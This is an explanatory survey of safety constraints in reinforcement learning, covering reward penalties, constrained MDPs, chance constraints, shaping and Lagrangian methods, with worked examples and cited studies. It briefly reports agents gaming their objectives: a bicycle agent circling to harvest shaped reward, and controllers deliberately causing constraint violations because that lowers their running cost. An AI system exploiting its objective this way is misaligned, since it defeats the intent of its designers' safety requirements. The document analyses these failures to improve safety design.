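# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning objectives: what they improve and what they do not guarantee

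## What the agent optimises and what counts as a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. AlphaGo learned to play Go this way. Engineers use the same method for robots and self-driving cars, and AI developers use it to fine-tune language models.

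An agent has to explore before it knows what its actions do, and some of what it tries will be unsafe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent trained with penalties for unsafe actions may still choose one after training, when it is acting on the best of its knowledge. They sort the remedies into three families. Designers can shape the reward to favour safe actions, add a second signal for danger and constrain it, or block unsafe actions before they reach the environment.

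Any of these methods can reduce accidents, but only some come with a proof that the finished system meets a stated safety requirement. Researchers use "safe" for both results, so this section specifies what the agent is optimising and what a proof would have to contain.

### Policies, returns and gradients

The standard model in reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a small Pac-Man game as its example. The state holds the positions of Pac-Man, a ghost and some food, and the agent can steer in four directions or carry on. It gets +100 for reaching the food and −1 otherwise.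 The safety requirement is to avoid the ghost, but the reward has no term for the ghost. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid it only to the extent that an encounter would keep the agent from the food or delay it.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. In current practice it is usually a neural network that maps the state to a probability for each action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The environment and the policy both involve chance, so the same policy earns different returns in different episodes. The agent maximises the average of these returns, called the expected return and written J_r(π).

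The value function of a policy π gives the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows π. An algorithm can use these values to judge a state without playing every episode to its end.

Most of the methods that matter here improve the policy by a policy gradient. The algorithm runs some episodes, and then changes the network's weights θ so that actions from good episodes become more probable and actions from bad ones less. In symbols, the direction of change is

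∇J_r(θ) = E[ Σ_t (G − b) ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

where G is the return of the episode, b is a baseline such as the average return, and ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the change in the weights that makes the chosen action more likely in that state. An episode that did better than the baseline pushes its own actions up.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula holds when G is any bounded function of the whole episode, not just a reward, given a smoothness condition on the policy. G could be the number of collisions, or 1 if the robot collided and 0 if it did not. The same method that raises reward can therefore also lower danger, which is why so much of the field works through the objective. But it estimates danger only from sampled episodes. If a policy collides once in a thousand episodes, about nine in ten batches of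 100 episodes contain no collision, and such a batch gives an estimate of zero for both the collision rate and its gradient.

### A cost beside the reward

Instead of folding danger into the reward, a designer can record it separately. A cost c(s, a) is a second number that arrives with each step, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, or a larger number for a harder impact. Its expected total over an episode is J_c(π). A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, then asks for the best-paid policy among those whose expected cost stays within a budget d. In the form that Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use:

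maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

The designer has to specify what counts as cost, over what length of time, and how much of it is acceptable on average, but no longer has to decide how many points of reward to deduct for a collision.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this formulation's popularity to convenience. Expected cost has the same structure as expected reward, so value functions and policy gradients apply to both. Linear programming solves the problem exactly for a small environment with known probabilities, but Goodall and colleagues put the limit of tractability somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 states. A robot with a camera has far more states than that, so the usual approach is to train a network on reward minus weighted cost. The weight (the Lagrange multiplier) rises while the policy is over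 budget and falls while it is under.

### Three requirements that are easy to confuse

"Keep the robot from hitting things" can mean that the expected cost stays within a budget, that the probability of any collision in an episode stays below a bound, or that no collision ever happens. One example is a warehouse cart that incurs a cost of 1 each time it strikes a shelf and can be driven by any of three policies.

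| Policy | Behaviour | Expected cost per trip | Expected cost at most 0.1? | Probability of any strike at most 0.02? | No strike ever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One strike in 5% of trips | 0.05 | Yes | No | No |
| B | Wedges itself and strikes 20 times, in 1% of trips | 0.20 | No | Yes | No |
| C | No strikes | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Policy A uses half its budget and still hits a shelf on one trip in twenty. It is a correct solution to the CMDP, because the CMDP limits an average. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that a policy can satisfy its budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, and proposes turning the remaining budget into a limit on each action.

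Policy B shows that expected cost and collision probability can also disagree in the other direction. The probability of at least one strike can never exceed the expected number of strikes, so a budget of 0.02 on the expected number would also keep the probability at or below 0.02. Wachi and colleagues give this inequality as the standard way to approximate a limit on probability, which is hard to optimise directly. The approximation is conservative, so it would rule out policy B even though B meets the probability limit.

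A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) defines it as a requirement that the total cost of an episode be at most a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed violation probability. If d = 0 and each collision has a cost of 1, the probability of any collision in an episode must be at most δ. The bound needs a time span because risk accumulates. A drone with a one in a thousand chance of a collision in each minute of flight has a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision in 1,000 minutes, and over unlimited time the chance approaches one.

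With chance constraints in particular, the optimiser may make use of the violation probability δ that the constraint allows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) reports controllers that actively cause violations because doing so lowers the running cost (the quantity the controller minimises, the counterpart of a reward). In the paper's simplest test environment, this cost averaged 16.38 on runs that kept the constraint and 0.96 on runs that broke it. When the objective counted only the performance of runs that kept the constraint, the averages were 16.23 and 6.85. The average for safe runs barely changed, and the controller could no longer improve its objective by lowering the running cost on runs that broke the constraint.

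The strictest requirement is that violations have probability zero. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this in terms of the highest cost along a run. If the system must never enter a region, the peak cost has to stay under the threshold with probability 1, and a low total cost is not enough. But the method constrains the expected peak cost, which matches the strict requirement only when the system is deterministic.

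In principle, a CMDP can forbid violations entirely by setting the budget to exactly d = 0. Costs are non-negative, so their average is zero only if no violation has any probability of happening. This is hard to achieve in practice because policy-gradient methods commonly keep some probability on every action, including the unsafe ones. It is also hard to verify, because an average over sampled episodes cannot distinguish a violation probability of zero from one in a million. Wachi and colleagues note that such strict requirements usually give higher safety and lower reward.

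### What makes a guarantee formal

A formal guarantee consists of a specification, a safety model and a proof, which together show that the trained policy meets a requirement. Writing the requirement into the training problem does not show this.

The specification states precisely what must hold, such as "the robot never touches the wall". The safety model describes how the system and its surroundings can behave, as far as that matters for the specification. The proof shows that the specification holds for everything the model allows. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the same arrangement in terms of formal methods, the field of computer science that proves programs correct. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and outputs yes or no, sometimes with a certificate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*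 (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing more than can really happen.

A simple example has all three parts. A robot drives toward a wall at no more than 1 metre per second, and its brakes act at once and slow it by at least 2 metres per second every second. Its controller brakes fully when the wall is 0.3 metres away. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it is at most 0.25 metres, and the robot always stops at least 5 centimetres from the wall. This proof is complete and needs no test drives. But if the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second every second, a robot moving at top speed needs 0.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 0.6 metres per second. The proof contains no mistake,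 but the safety model it relies on left out wet floors.

Könighofer and colleagues make the same point about shields, components that let only verified actions reach the environment. A shield's guarantee is always relative to the model, so a shield that keeps the system out of every state marked "collision" cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. Specifications can also be narrower than they sound. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by somebody else does not count as a violation. This may be the only kind of safety that can be proved for a car in traffic, but readers who take "provably safe" to mean "no collisions" will be misled.

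Krasowski and colleagues also supply the most useful division of the field, by the strength of what each method establishes.

*Soft constraints* add safety to the training objective. The agent can still take any action, and training usually moves it toward a safer policy but gives no formal guarantee. Reward penalties and the usual CMDP methods are both soft constraints. Their great advantage is that they need no model of the environment, since the agent learns from experience what is dangerous. Krasowski and colleagues recommend them where unsafe actions do no major damage.

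Methods with *probabilistic guarantees* use a probabilistic model, given or estimated from data, to restrict what the agent may do. They bound how often the agent acts unsafely, but some unsafe actions will still occur.

*Hard guarantees* mean that the agent takes only actions that a verification step has shown to be safe. This requires a safety model that covers all the relevant behaviour of the real system, including disturbances and anything the designers are unsure about. Krasowski and colleagues say the approach does not apply when no such model is available. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a broader AI safety research agenda, draws much the same line between the two upper levels, distinguishing systems that are guaranteed to meet their specification from those that meet it with a guaranteed probability.

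These levels describe the strength of a guarantee, which is separate from the strictness of the three requirements in the cart example. A designer can require zero collisions and train the agent with a collision penalty, but the penalty doesn't guarantee that the requirement will be met. A theorem can also guarantee a weak requirement, such as keeping expected cost within budget. Both the requirement and the guarantee can involve probabilities. In the statement "with 95 per cent confidence, this policy collides on at most 1 per cent of trips", the 1 per cent refers to collisions on the road, and the 95 per cent reflects uncertainty about whether the learner happened to get representative data.

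Vignola and colleagues combine them in this way. With high probability, every policy their method runs keeps its expected cost within budget. To prove this, they assume Gaussian noise, a prior model whose error has a known bound, and at least one policy that is safe with a margin under all dynamics in a set defined by that bound. They explain that without structural assumptions about the unknown dynamics, nobody can certify any policy as safe. The guarantee concerns average cost per episode, so policy A in the table would satisfy it.

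### During training, in use, and in the limit

Safety during training is separate from safety in use. Crashes in a simulator may waste only computing time, but a single crash may destroy a physical robot that is still learning. Vignola and colleagues therefore require every policy the algorithm tries during training to stay within the budget, and observe that many CMDP algorithms provide safety only at convergence. A guarantee can also cover use alone, as when engineers verify a network after training it. Krasowski and colleagues exclude such methods from their survey because they reserve "provably safe" for guarantees that cover both training and use.

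Wachi and colleagues tabulate which algorithms have a safety guarantee during training, after convergence, or both. Their table lists neither guarantee for Constrained Policy Optimization and PPO-Lagrangian, two of the most widely implemented methods. Among the methods that learn by interacting with an environment under an expected-cost budget, only DOPE has both. Vignola and colleagues class DOPE as a tabular method. Tabular methods store a separate entry for every state and do not scale well to continuous problems such as robot control.

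A guarantee that holds "after convergence" may not hold for the network that somebody saves to disk, because the theorem describes the limit of training and the saved network comes from a finite number of updates. Suppose the policy after update k has an expected cost of d + 1/k, where d is the budget. The expected cost converges to the budget, but every policy in the sequence exceeds it. The excess after 1,000 updates is a harmless 0.001, but we know that only because the example gives a rate of convergence, which a convergence theorem alone does not. Many such theorems also apply to tables of values rather than neural networks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the assumption that tabular convergence carries over to networks among the field's common pitfalls.

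Mestres and colleagues give a bound that covers every policy in a run of K updates, which makes it more useful than a pure limit theorem. If the starting policy is safe, the probability that no later policy exceeds the constraint by more than a stated slack is at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the failure probability for each update. The slack shrinks as the algorithm collects more episodes per update, down to a floor set by the bias in its estimates. Tightening the constraint by the size of the slack removes the excess.

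For estimates that never exceed 1 in size, a sampling tolerance of 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires about 166,000 episodes per update to estimate the constraint, and about 40 billion to estimate its gradient for a network with 100,000 weights. After 1,000 updates, the stated probability, 1 − 1,000 × 0.001, has fallen to zero. Worst-case bounds are often this loose, and the algorithm may behave far better than the theorem guarantees. Mestres and colleagues used it to train policies that ran on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further adjustment. These experiments are evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem does not cover the networks used in them because, as Mestres and colleagues say, their implementation does not meet some of its assumptions.

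### A robot with two routes

A small decision problem is enough to compare the methods' requirements. A robot carries a package across a building and can take one of two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 and leads to a collision with probability 0.01. The long route earns 8 and never leads to a collision.

Each collision has a cost of 1. The reward for the short route is 10 whether or not the robot collides, so collisions affect only the cost. A policy here is the probability that the robot takes the short route on a given trip. The specification is "the robot never collides", and at least one policy meets it because the long route is always open. The designer knows the exact rewards and probabilities, whereas a real agent would have to estimate them from its own trips.

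## Penalties for unsafe behaviour in the reward

The simplest way to make an agent take account of danger is to subtract a fixed penalty P from its reward every time something unsafe happens. The robot with two routes collides on one in a hundred trips along the short route, so that route is worth 10 − 0.01P on average. The long route is still worth 8, which is more than the short route only if P is above 200. With a penalty of 100, the short route is worth 9, so a robot that maximises its return perfectly will take it on every trip and collide on 1 per cent of them.

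The penalty needed to deter the robot from taking a risk depends on how much reward it gains by taking it. If a locked door lengthened the long route and cut that route's reward to 5, P would have to exceed 500. If the designer had set P at 300, the robot would go back to the short route.

The robot also has to learn how likely a collision is. Suppose it estimates the probability at 0.004 instead of the true 0.01. The threshold becomes 2 / 0.004 = 500, so a penalty of 300, which is ample at the true probability, is too small. The robot values the short route at 10 − 0.004 × 300 = 8.8 and takes it, although the route is worth 7. This error can arise by chance. A robot that has collided once in 250 trips on the short route would estimate 0.004, and the chance of at most one collision in 250 trips is 29 per cent. After 100 trips there is a 37 per cent chance that it has not collided. Its estimate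 is then zero, and no penalty will change its choice.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers also add rewards to speed up learning. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent may wander for a long time before finding it, so the designer adds small rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, because it earned reward on part of each lap.

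Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s′ the discounted change in potential:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward by moving to a state with higher potential and loses it by moving back, so going in a circle earns nothing extra. Their theorem is that adding this reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any Φ. When the added rewards are summed over an episode, every potential between the first state and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. If the final state has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, and no policy can affect that. Klassen points out that the value of every policy shifts by the same amount,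 so the shaping preserves near-optimal policies too.

For the same reason, potential-based shaping cannot fix a reward whose optimal policy is unsafe. Suppose there is no discounting and the designer gives the short route a potential of −300 to keep the robot out. The robot loses 300 on entering the route and gets 300 back on leaving, so the trip is still worth 10. A collision penalty can change the robot's choice because the robot never gets it back.

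Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from different estimates of each action's value. The shaping therefore only makes the learner's initial estimates better or worse. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other added reward will change the optimal policy in some environment, so a designer without further knowledge of the environment needs the potential-based form to guarantee that the optimal policy is preserved. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by describing all the reward changes that preserve optimal policies.

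### How large a penalty is large enough

Under stricter conditions, a penalty can guarantee that the optimal policy is safe. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) studied vehicles with two controllers, an experimental one and a backup intended to keep the vehicle safe. At each step, the policy chooses which controller to use, and a typical reward is one point for every step under the experimental controller.

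Their theorem concerns a system with n states, no randomness, a discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and r_max. The designer replaces the reward in every unsafe state with

−r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ))

If any safe policy exists, the optimal policy under the new reward is safe and earns at least as much of the original reward as any other safe policy.

The proof concerns policies that always choose the same action in the same state. If such a policy ever reaches an unsafe state, it does so within the first n states it visits, because after that it must have repeated a state and will go round the same loop for ever. The ordinary rewards in a run total at most r_max / (1 − γ), and the penalty is large enough to outweigh this even after discounting. Every unsafe policy of this kind therefore has a negative return, while every safe policy has a return of zero or more.

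The theorem also holds for systems with randomness, but the penalty has to be larger. Miller and colleagues divide it by the probability of the least likely path of n steps, which in the worst case is bⁿ, where b is the smallest non-zero probability of any single transition. For the two-route problem, modelled with five states, γ = 0.99 and b = 0.01, this formula gives a penalty of about 10 trillion. Someone who knows the model can calculate that a little over 200 is enough.

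The theorem requires a finite model, correctly labelled unsafe states and an exactly optimal policy. Training a neural network does not normally produce an exactly optimal policy, and a nearly optimal one can be unsafe. With a penalty of 300, a robot that always takes the long route earns 8 per trip on average, while one that takes the short route on 1 per cent of its trips earns 7.99. The difference would be too small to notice on a training curve, but the second robot collides once in 10,000 trips, which violates the specification "the robot never collides".

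A bigger penalty lowers the reward for such lapses but does not rule them out. With a penalty of one million, the same robot averages about −92 per trip on the short route, far below the 8 it would get from the alternative. But 99 per cent of its batches of 100 trips contain no collision, and in those the short route gives a reward of 10 per trip, so the policy gradient pushes the robot towards it. The objective does not prevent the robot from taking the short route again, though a shield could do so by blocking the action.

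The experiments by Miller and colleagues have the same gap between theorem and training. They trained neural networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, on five simulated scenarios that ranged from cruise control to a formation of aircraft. They substituted the episode length, 150 or 400 steps, for n. With their discount of 0.995 and a maximum reward of 1, the formula gives penalties of about 424 and 1,485. They tested the network after every round of training and kept the best-performing version that tested safe. One scenario needed layers of 1,024 units instead of 512 to reach a safe policy, although network size is not a factor in the theorem.

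None of the selected networks violated the safety requirement in 100 randomised trials per scenario. In the scenario with a single aircraft, the network left the experimental controller in charge 89 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for a standard method that computes everywhere the aircraft could go next. In two other scenarios, however, the standard method also had no violations and used the experimental controller more than the network did. In one of them, it used that controller 78 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the network. Miller and colleagues conclude that training had found a safe policy there but not an optimal one. The theorem covers only optimal policies, so the evidence that these networks are safe comes from the trials.

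### Rewards derived from temporal logic

A penalty on unsafe states is enough for a rule such as "never touch the wall", but many requirements concern order and timing. Engineers often write these in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "next". *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that whenever one signal rises, a second must rise within the next five time steps.

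An agent that sees only the current signals cannot tell whether it is about to break this rule, because that depends on how long ago the first signal rose. The usual solution is to convert the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the relevant history. In this example, the automaton would have a state for "nothing pending", one for each number of steps waited, and one for "violated". The agent observes the automaton's state along with the environment's, and its reward depends on both. A penalty on entering "violated" then applies to exactly the histories that break the rule.

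According to Könighofer and colleagues, training with such a reward produces policies that maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. Nobody has to translate the requirement into reward values by hand, which removes one source of error. But the highest achievable probability may be less than one, and a network that has not converged may not reach it. Könighofer and colleagues add that these rewards reduce the risk of violations after training, but that safety during training requires separate restrictions on what the agent may try.

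Some requirements also cannot be enforced with a penalty. Miller and colleagues describe a system in which the agent has to visit a goal at least once, but each visit means giving up reward collected elsewhere. Because future rewards count for less, the agent always does better by postponing the visit. No policy is therefore best among those that visit the goal, so no penalty could make one optimal. Their theorem holds for requirements to avoid something, which an agent cannot satisfy by complying later.

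Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, combine formal requirements with potential-based shaping. In their running example, a cart balancing a pole must tilt the pole to pass under a hanging obstacle. The designer labels each requirement as safety, target or comfort. Violating a safety requirement incurs a cost of 1, and each safety requirement has its own cost budget. The agent earns a reward for reaching the target, and a potential function built from the target and comfort requirements guides it there. The shaping theorem ensures that this guidance does not change the optimal policy.

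They also add a check before each new policy goes into use:

1. The current policy runs for a number of episodes, and the algorithm uses part of the data to train a candidate.
2. It estimates the candidate's expected cost from the rest of the data. To do this it gives each recorded episode a weight, the probability of its actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the current policy.
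3. It computes an upper confidence bound on that cost. If the bound is no higher than the threshold, usually the current policy's estimated cost, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise the current policy stays.

Berducci and Grosu prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the update does not raise any of the expected costs. This guarantee is useful where a bad update could wreck a machine. In their cart-pole experiment with δ = 0.05, an ordinary policy-gradient method learned faster than the checked method when its step size was well chosen. With steps ten times larger, the ordinary method's cost swung widely, while the checked method kept improving with only small fluctuations.

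The guarantee compares each policy with the one before it, so a policy can pass every check and still be unsafe if the first policy was unsafe. It also assumes that the cost estimates follow a normal distribution, which is a poor assumption for rare accidents. If the test data contain no violation, every weighted cost is zero and so is the upper bound, whatever the candidate policy does. For example, a robot might have about a 60 per cent chance of completing 50 test trips on the short route without a collision. If it did so, it could switch to that route permanently and pass the check.

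### Penalties set too low

All these methods assume that the designer has chosen sensible numbers. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked this for 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compute the return for two simple scenarios, one in which the car stays parked and one in which it drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

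For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate above which a car would earn more reward on average by staying parked. Under the stricter of the two, a car would still earn more by driving even if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. (One of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where real road standards do not apply.) The same calculation works for any penalty. If the two-route robot could also stay where it is for a reward of 0, then with a penalty of 300, a 10-point trip would be worthwhile at any collision probability below 10 / 300, or 3.3 per cent.

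There is a practical reason why designers keep these penalties low. An untrained car crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it learns, correctly, that it should not drive, and then it never gets the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or beginning with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. (Lagrangian methods also change the weight during training, but they adjust it to a cost budget.)

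They found that at least 13 of the 19 publications also used reward shaping, which included rewards for habits such as staying in lane. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They studied eight of these 13 publications in detail, and none separated the shaping rewards from the true objective or discussed whether shaping changed the optimal policy.

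### Waymo's safety reward for driving

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) avoided much of this design problem by having their system learn most of its behaviour from human drivers. The study came from the self-driving car company Waymo, with researchers from Google and Berkeley. The team described it as the first use of combined imitation and reinforcement learning on large amounts of real human driving data.

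A policy that only imitates has a known weakness. Dangerous situations are rare in the recordings, and nothing in the training tells the policy that a collision is worse than any other departure from what the human did. Lu and colleagues therefore trained the policy on a sum of two terms:

maximise E[ Σ_t γᵗ r_t ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first term is the expected return from a safety reward. The second term grows as the policy gives higher probability to the human drivers' actions, and λ sets its weight.

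The reward r has two parts. One is zero while the car is at least a metre from the nearest vehicle and falls steadily to −1 at contact. The other starts to fall when the car comes within a metre of the road's edge, reaches −1 at the edge and −2 a metre beyond it. This graded penalty led to fewer failures than a flat −1 for each safety event, probably because it gives the policy a signal before a collision happens. Neither part rewards progress, so a car parked well away from other vehicles and the road's edge would receive the maximum of zero, and the policy has to learn to make progress from the human data.

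The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate classifier estimated how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss, and Lu and colleagues used its scores to select the hardest 1, 10 and 50 per cent of segments. A test segment counted as a failure if the simulated car hit anything or left the road. The results below are for policies trained on the hardest 10 per cent, averaged over three training runs.

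| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded actions | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation trained in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation plus safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the safety reward cut failures by 38 per cent compared with the better imitation method, from about 51 to 31 in a test set of 1,200 segments. On the full test set, the combined method did slightly worse than the better imitation method, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined method also covered less of the route, and some of the gain in safety may come from driving more slowly. Adding a small reward for progress took the car further without much loss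 of safety, but a large one made safety worse.

Lu and colleagues also sampled 40 of the remaining failures from the combined policy and 40 from the better imitation policy, and sorted them by cause. The combined policy had fewer sideswipes (8 against 16) and left the road less often (2 against 8). But it had 7 collisions after moving into another lane, while the imitation policy had none. The reward contains no term for traffic rules. Another road user ran into the car in 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of the imitation policy's.

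Those 15 are hard to interpret because the other road users in the simulator only replayed their recorded movements. If the car braked where the human had not, the vehicle behind drove into it, whereas a real driver might have stopped. A real driver might also have reacted dangerously to the car's unusual behaviour, which the recordings could not show. The study is therefore good evidence that a simple penalty reduces failures in difficult recorded situations, but much weaker evidence about how often the car would crash in traffic.

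*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Nuro, also combines imitation with reinforcement learning, for much the same reasons: imitation accumulates errors in unfamiliar situations, and a reward for human-like driving is hard to write down. Lu and colleagues had to choose the balance between the two terms by trial and error, and they proposed enforcing safety as an explicit constraint as a next step.

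## Lagrangian methods and the cost budget

Lagrangian methods replace the fixed penalty with one that the algorithm adjusts during training to try to keep the expected cost within the budget d.

### From a budget to a penalty

The Lagrangian puts the expected return and the constraint J_c(π) ≤ d into one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Suppose we choose, for each policy, the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes L. If the policy is over budget, J_c(π) − d is positive, so L falls without limit as λ grows. If the policy is within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_r(π). The policy with the highest of these smallest values therefore solves the CMDP.

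The algorithm works in the opposite order. For a given λ, it looks for the policy that maximises L, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc because λd is the same for every policy. It then adjusts λ and repeats. For any λ, the maximum of L is at least as high as the best return within the budget, since a policy that keeps to the budget loses nothing from the second term. The smallest of these maxima may be higher than the best return within the budget, and this difference is the duality gap.

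The two-route robot takes the short route with probability p, so its expected return is 8 + 2p and its expected cost is 0.01p. With a budget of 0.005, p can be at most one half. The best policy mixes the routes equally, earns 9 per trip and collides once in 200 trips on average. Its Lagrangian is

L = 8 + 0.005λ + p(2 − 0.01λ)

If λ is below 200, the bracket is positive and L is highest when the robot always takes the short route, while above 200, L is highest when it always takes the long one. At 200, L is 9 however often the robot takes each route. That value is the lowest maximum that any λ gives, and it equals the best return within the budget, so there is no duality gap.

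Even with the right multiplier, a policy that maximises L can exceed the cost budget. At λ = 200, a robot that always takes the short route also maximises L, but its expected cost is twice the budget. Even the correct solution, with p = 0.5, violates the specification "the robot never collides".

### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

PPO-Lagrangian applies this idea to neural networks, with PPO as the policy-gradient method. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, list the steps for a method of their own that turns into PPO-Lagrangian when its additional term is set to zero. Each round of training goes as follows:

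1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates J_c from their costs.
2. Two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, help to estimate the advantages of each recorded action. The reward advantage A_r is the extra reward the action leads to compared with the policy's average behaviour in that state, and the cost advantage A_c is the extra cost.
3. The algorithm makes actions with a high A_r − λA_c more probable. PPO compares each action's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to change the ratio by more than 20 per cent. The update stops early if the policy as a whole has changed too much.
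4. The algorithm replaces λ with max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate.

A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty λ during training, but the designer still has to choose its starting value and learning rate. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that a high learning rate makes λ oscillate and a low one slows training. A high starting value makes early exploration safer but can stop the agent from completing the task.

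They start λ at 0.001 and update it with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.035. While the gradient stays constant, Adam changes λ by about the learning rate at each update, so the two-route robot would need about 5,700 updates to raise λ to 200. The training runs of Belouadah and colleagues have 500 rounds, which would raise λ only to about 17.5, and the robot would still take the short route on every trip. Benchmark rewards have a different scale, but these settings, like a fixed penalty, do not suit every reward scale.

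### Oscillation and the average policy

Suppose the robot always finds the best policy for the current λ, λ starts at 5, and η is 2,000. While the robot takes the short route, its cost is 0.005 over budget and λ rises by 10 per round. After 20 rounds λ is 205, and the robot switches to the long route. Its cost is then 0.005 under budget, so λ falls to 195 and the robot switches back. From then on it alternates between the two routes, and no policy in the sequence mixes them.

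The average over all these policies is nevertheless close to the right answer, and the update rule explains why. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_c − d), so after K rounds the average excess over the budget is at most

(λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

If λ stays bounded, this shrinks towards zero as K grows. After 1,000 rounds, the robot's average cost is 0.0051 against a budget of 0.005. But the calculation doesn't limit the cost of any single policy, and the saved policy has a cost of either 0 or 0.01, depending on when training stops.

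Neural networks change more gradually, so the jumps become smoother oscillations. The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget, so it peaks just as the policy gets back within budget, and it keeps pushing the policy towards caution. It then falls until the policy is over budget again. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026) suggest in *SGPC* that inaccurate value estimates add to the problem, because a value network that has learned mainly from policies outside the safe region can be unreliable once the policy enters it. Their method uses the learned cost estimate to find a nearby action with lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards that action whenever the policy appears to be over the limit.

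One way to use the average itself is to deploy a mixture policy, which means saving every policy from training and picking one at random before each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this takes a lot of memory and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. A policy picked this way may exceed the budget by a wide margin. They say practitioners therefore deploy the final policy and give up the guarantee.

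### What the theorems prove and assume

The duality result for CMDPs comes from linear programming. For each state and action, let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the policy visits s and takes a. The expected return is then the sum of μ(s, a)r(s, a), and the expected cost is the sum of μ(s, a)c(s, a). Both are linear in μ, as are the equations that make μ consistent with the environment's transition probabilities. A linear programme with an optimal solution has no duality gap, so neither does a CMDP with finitely many states and actions.

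This argument assumes that every possible policy is available. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of them, and the corresponding values of μ may not form a set to which linear programming applies. A duality gap can then appear. Even without a gap, gradient training may not find the best policy for a given λ.

The usual convergence theorems for methods that alternate between updating π and λ show that the mixture policy's return can come within any chosen ε of the optimum while its cost exceeds the budget by at most ε. Lu, Lin and colleagues prove the same guarantee for the final policy, which is called last-iterate convergence. Several earlier papers had also proved last-iterate convergence, but mostly for tabular policies or for variants that are hard to use in practice.

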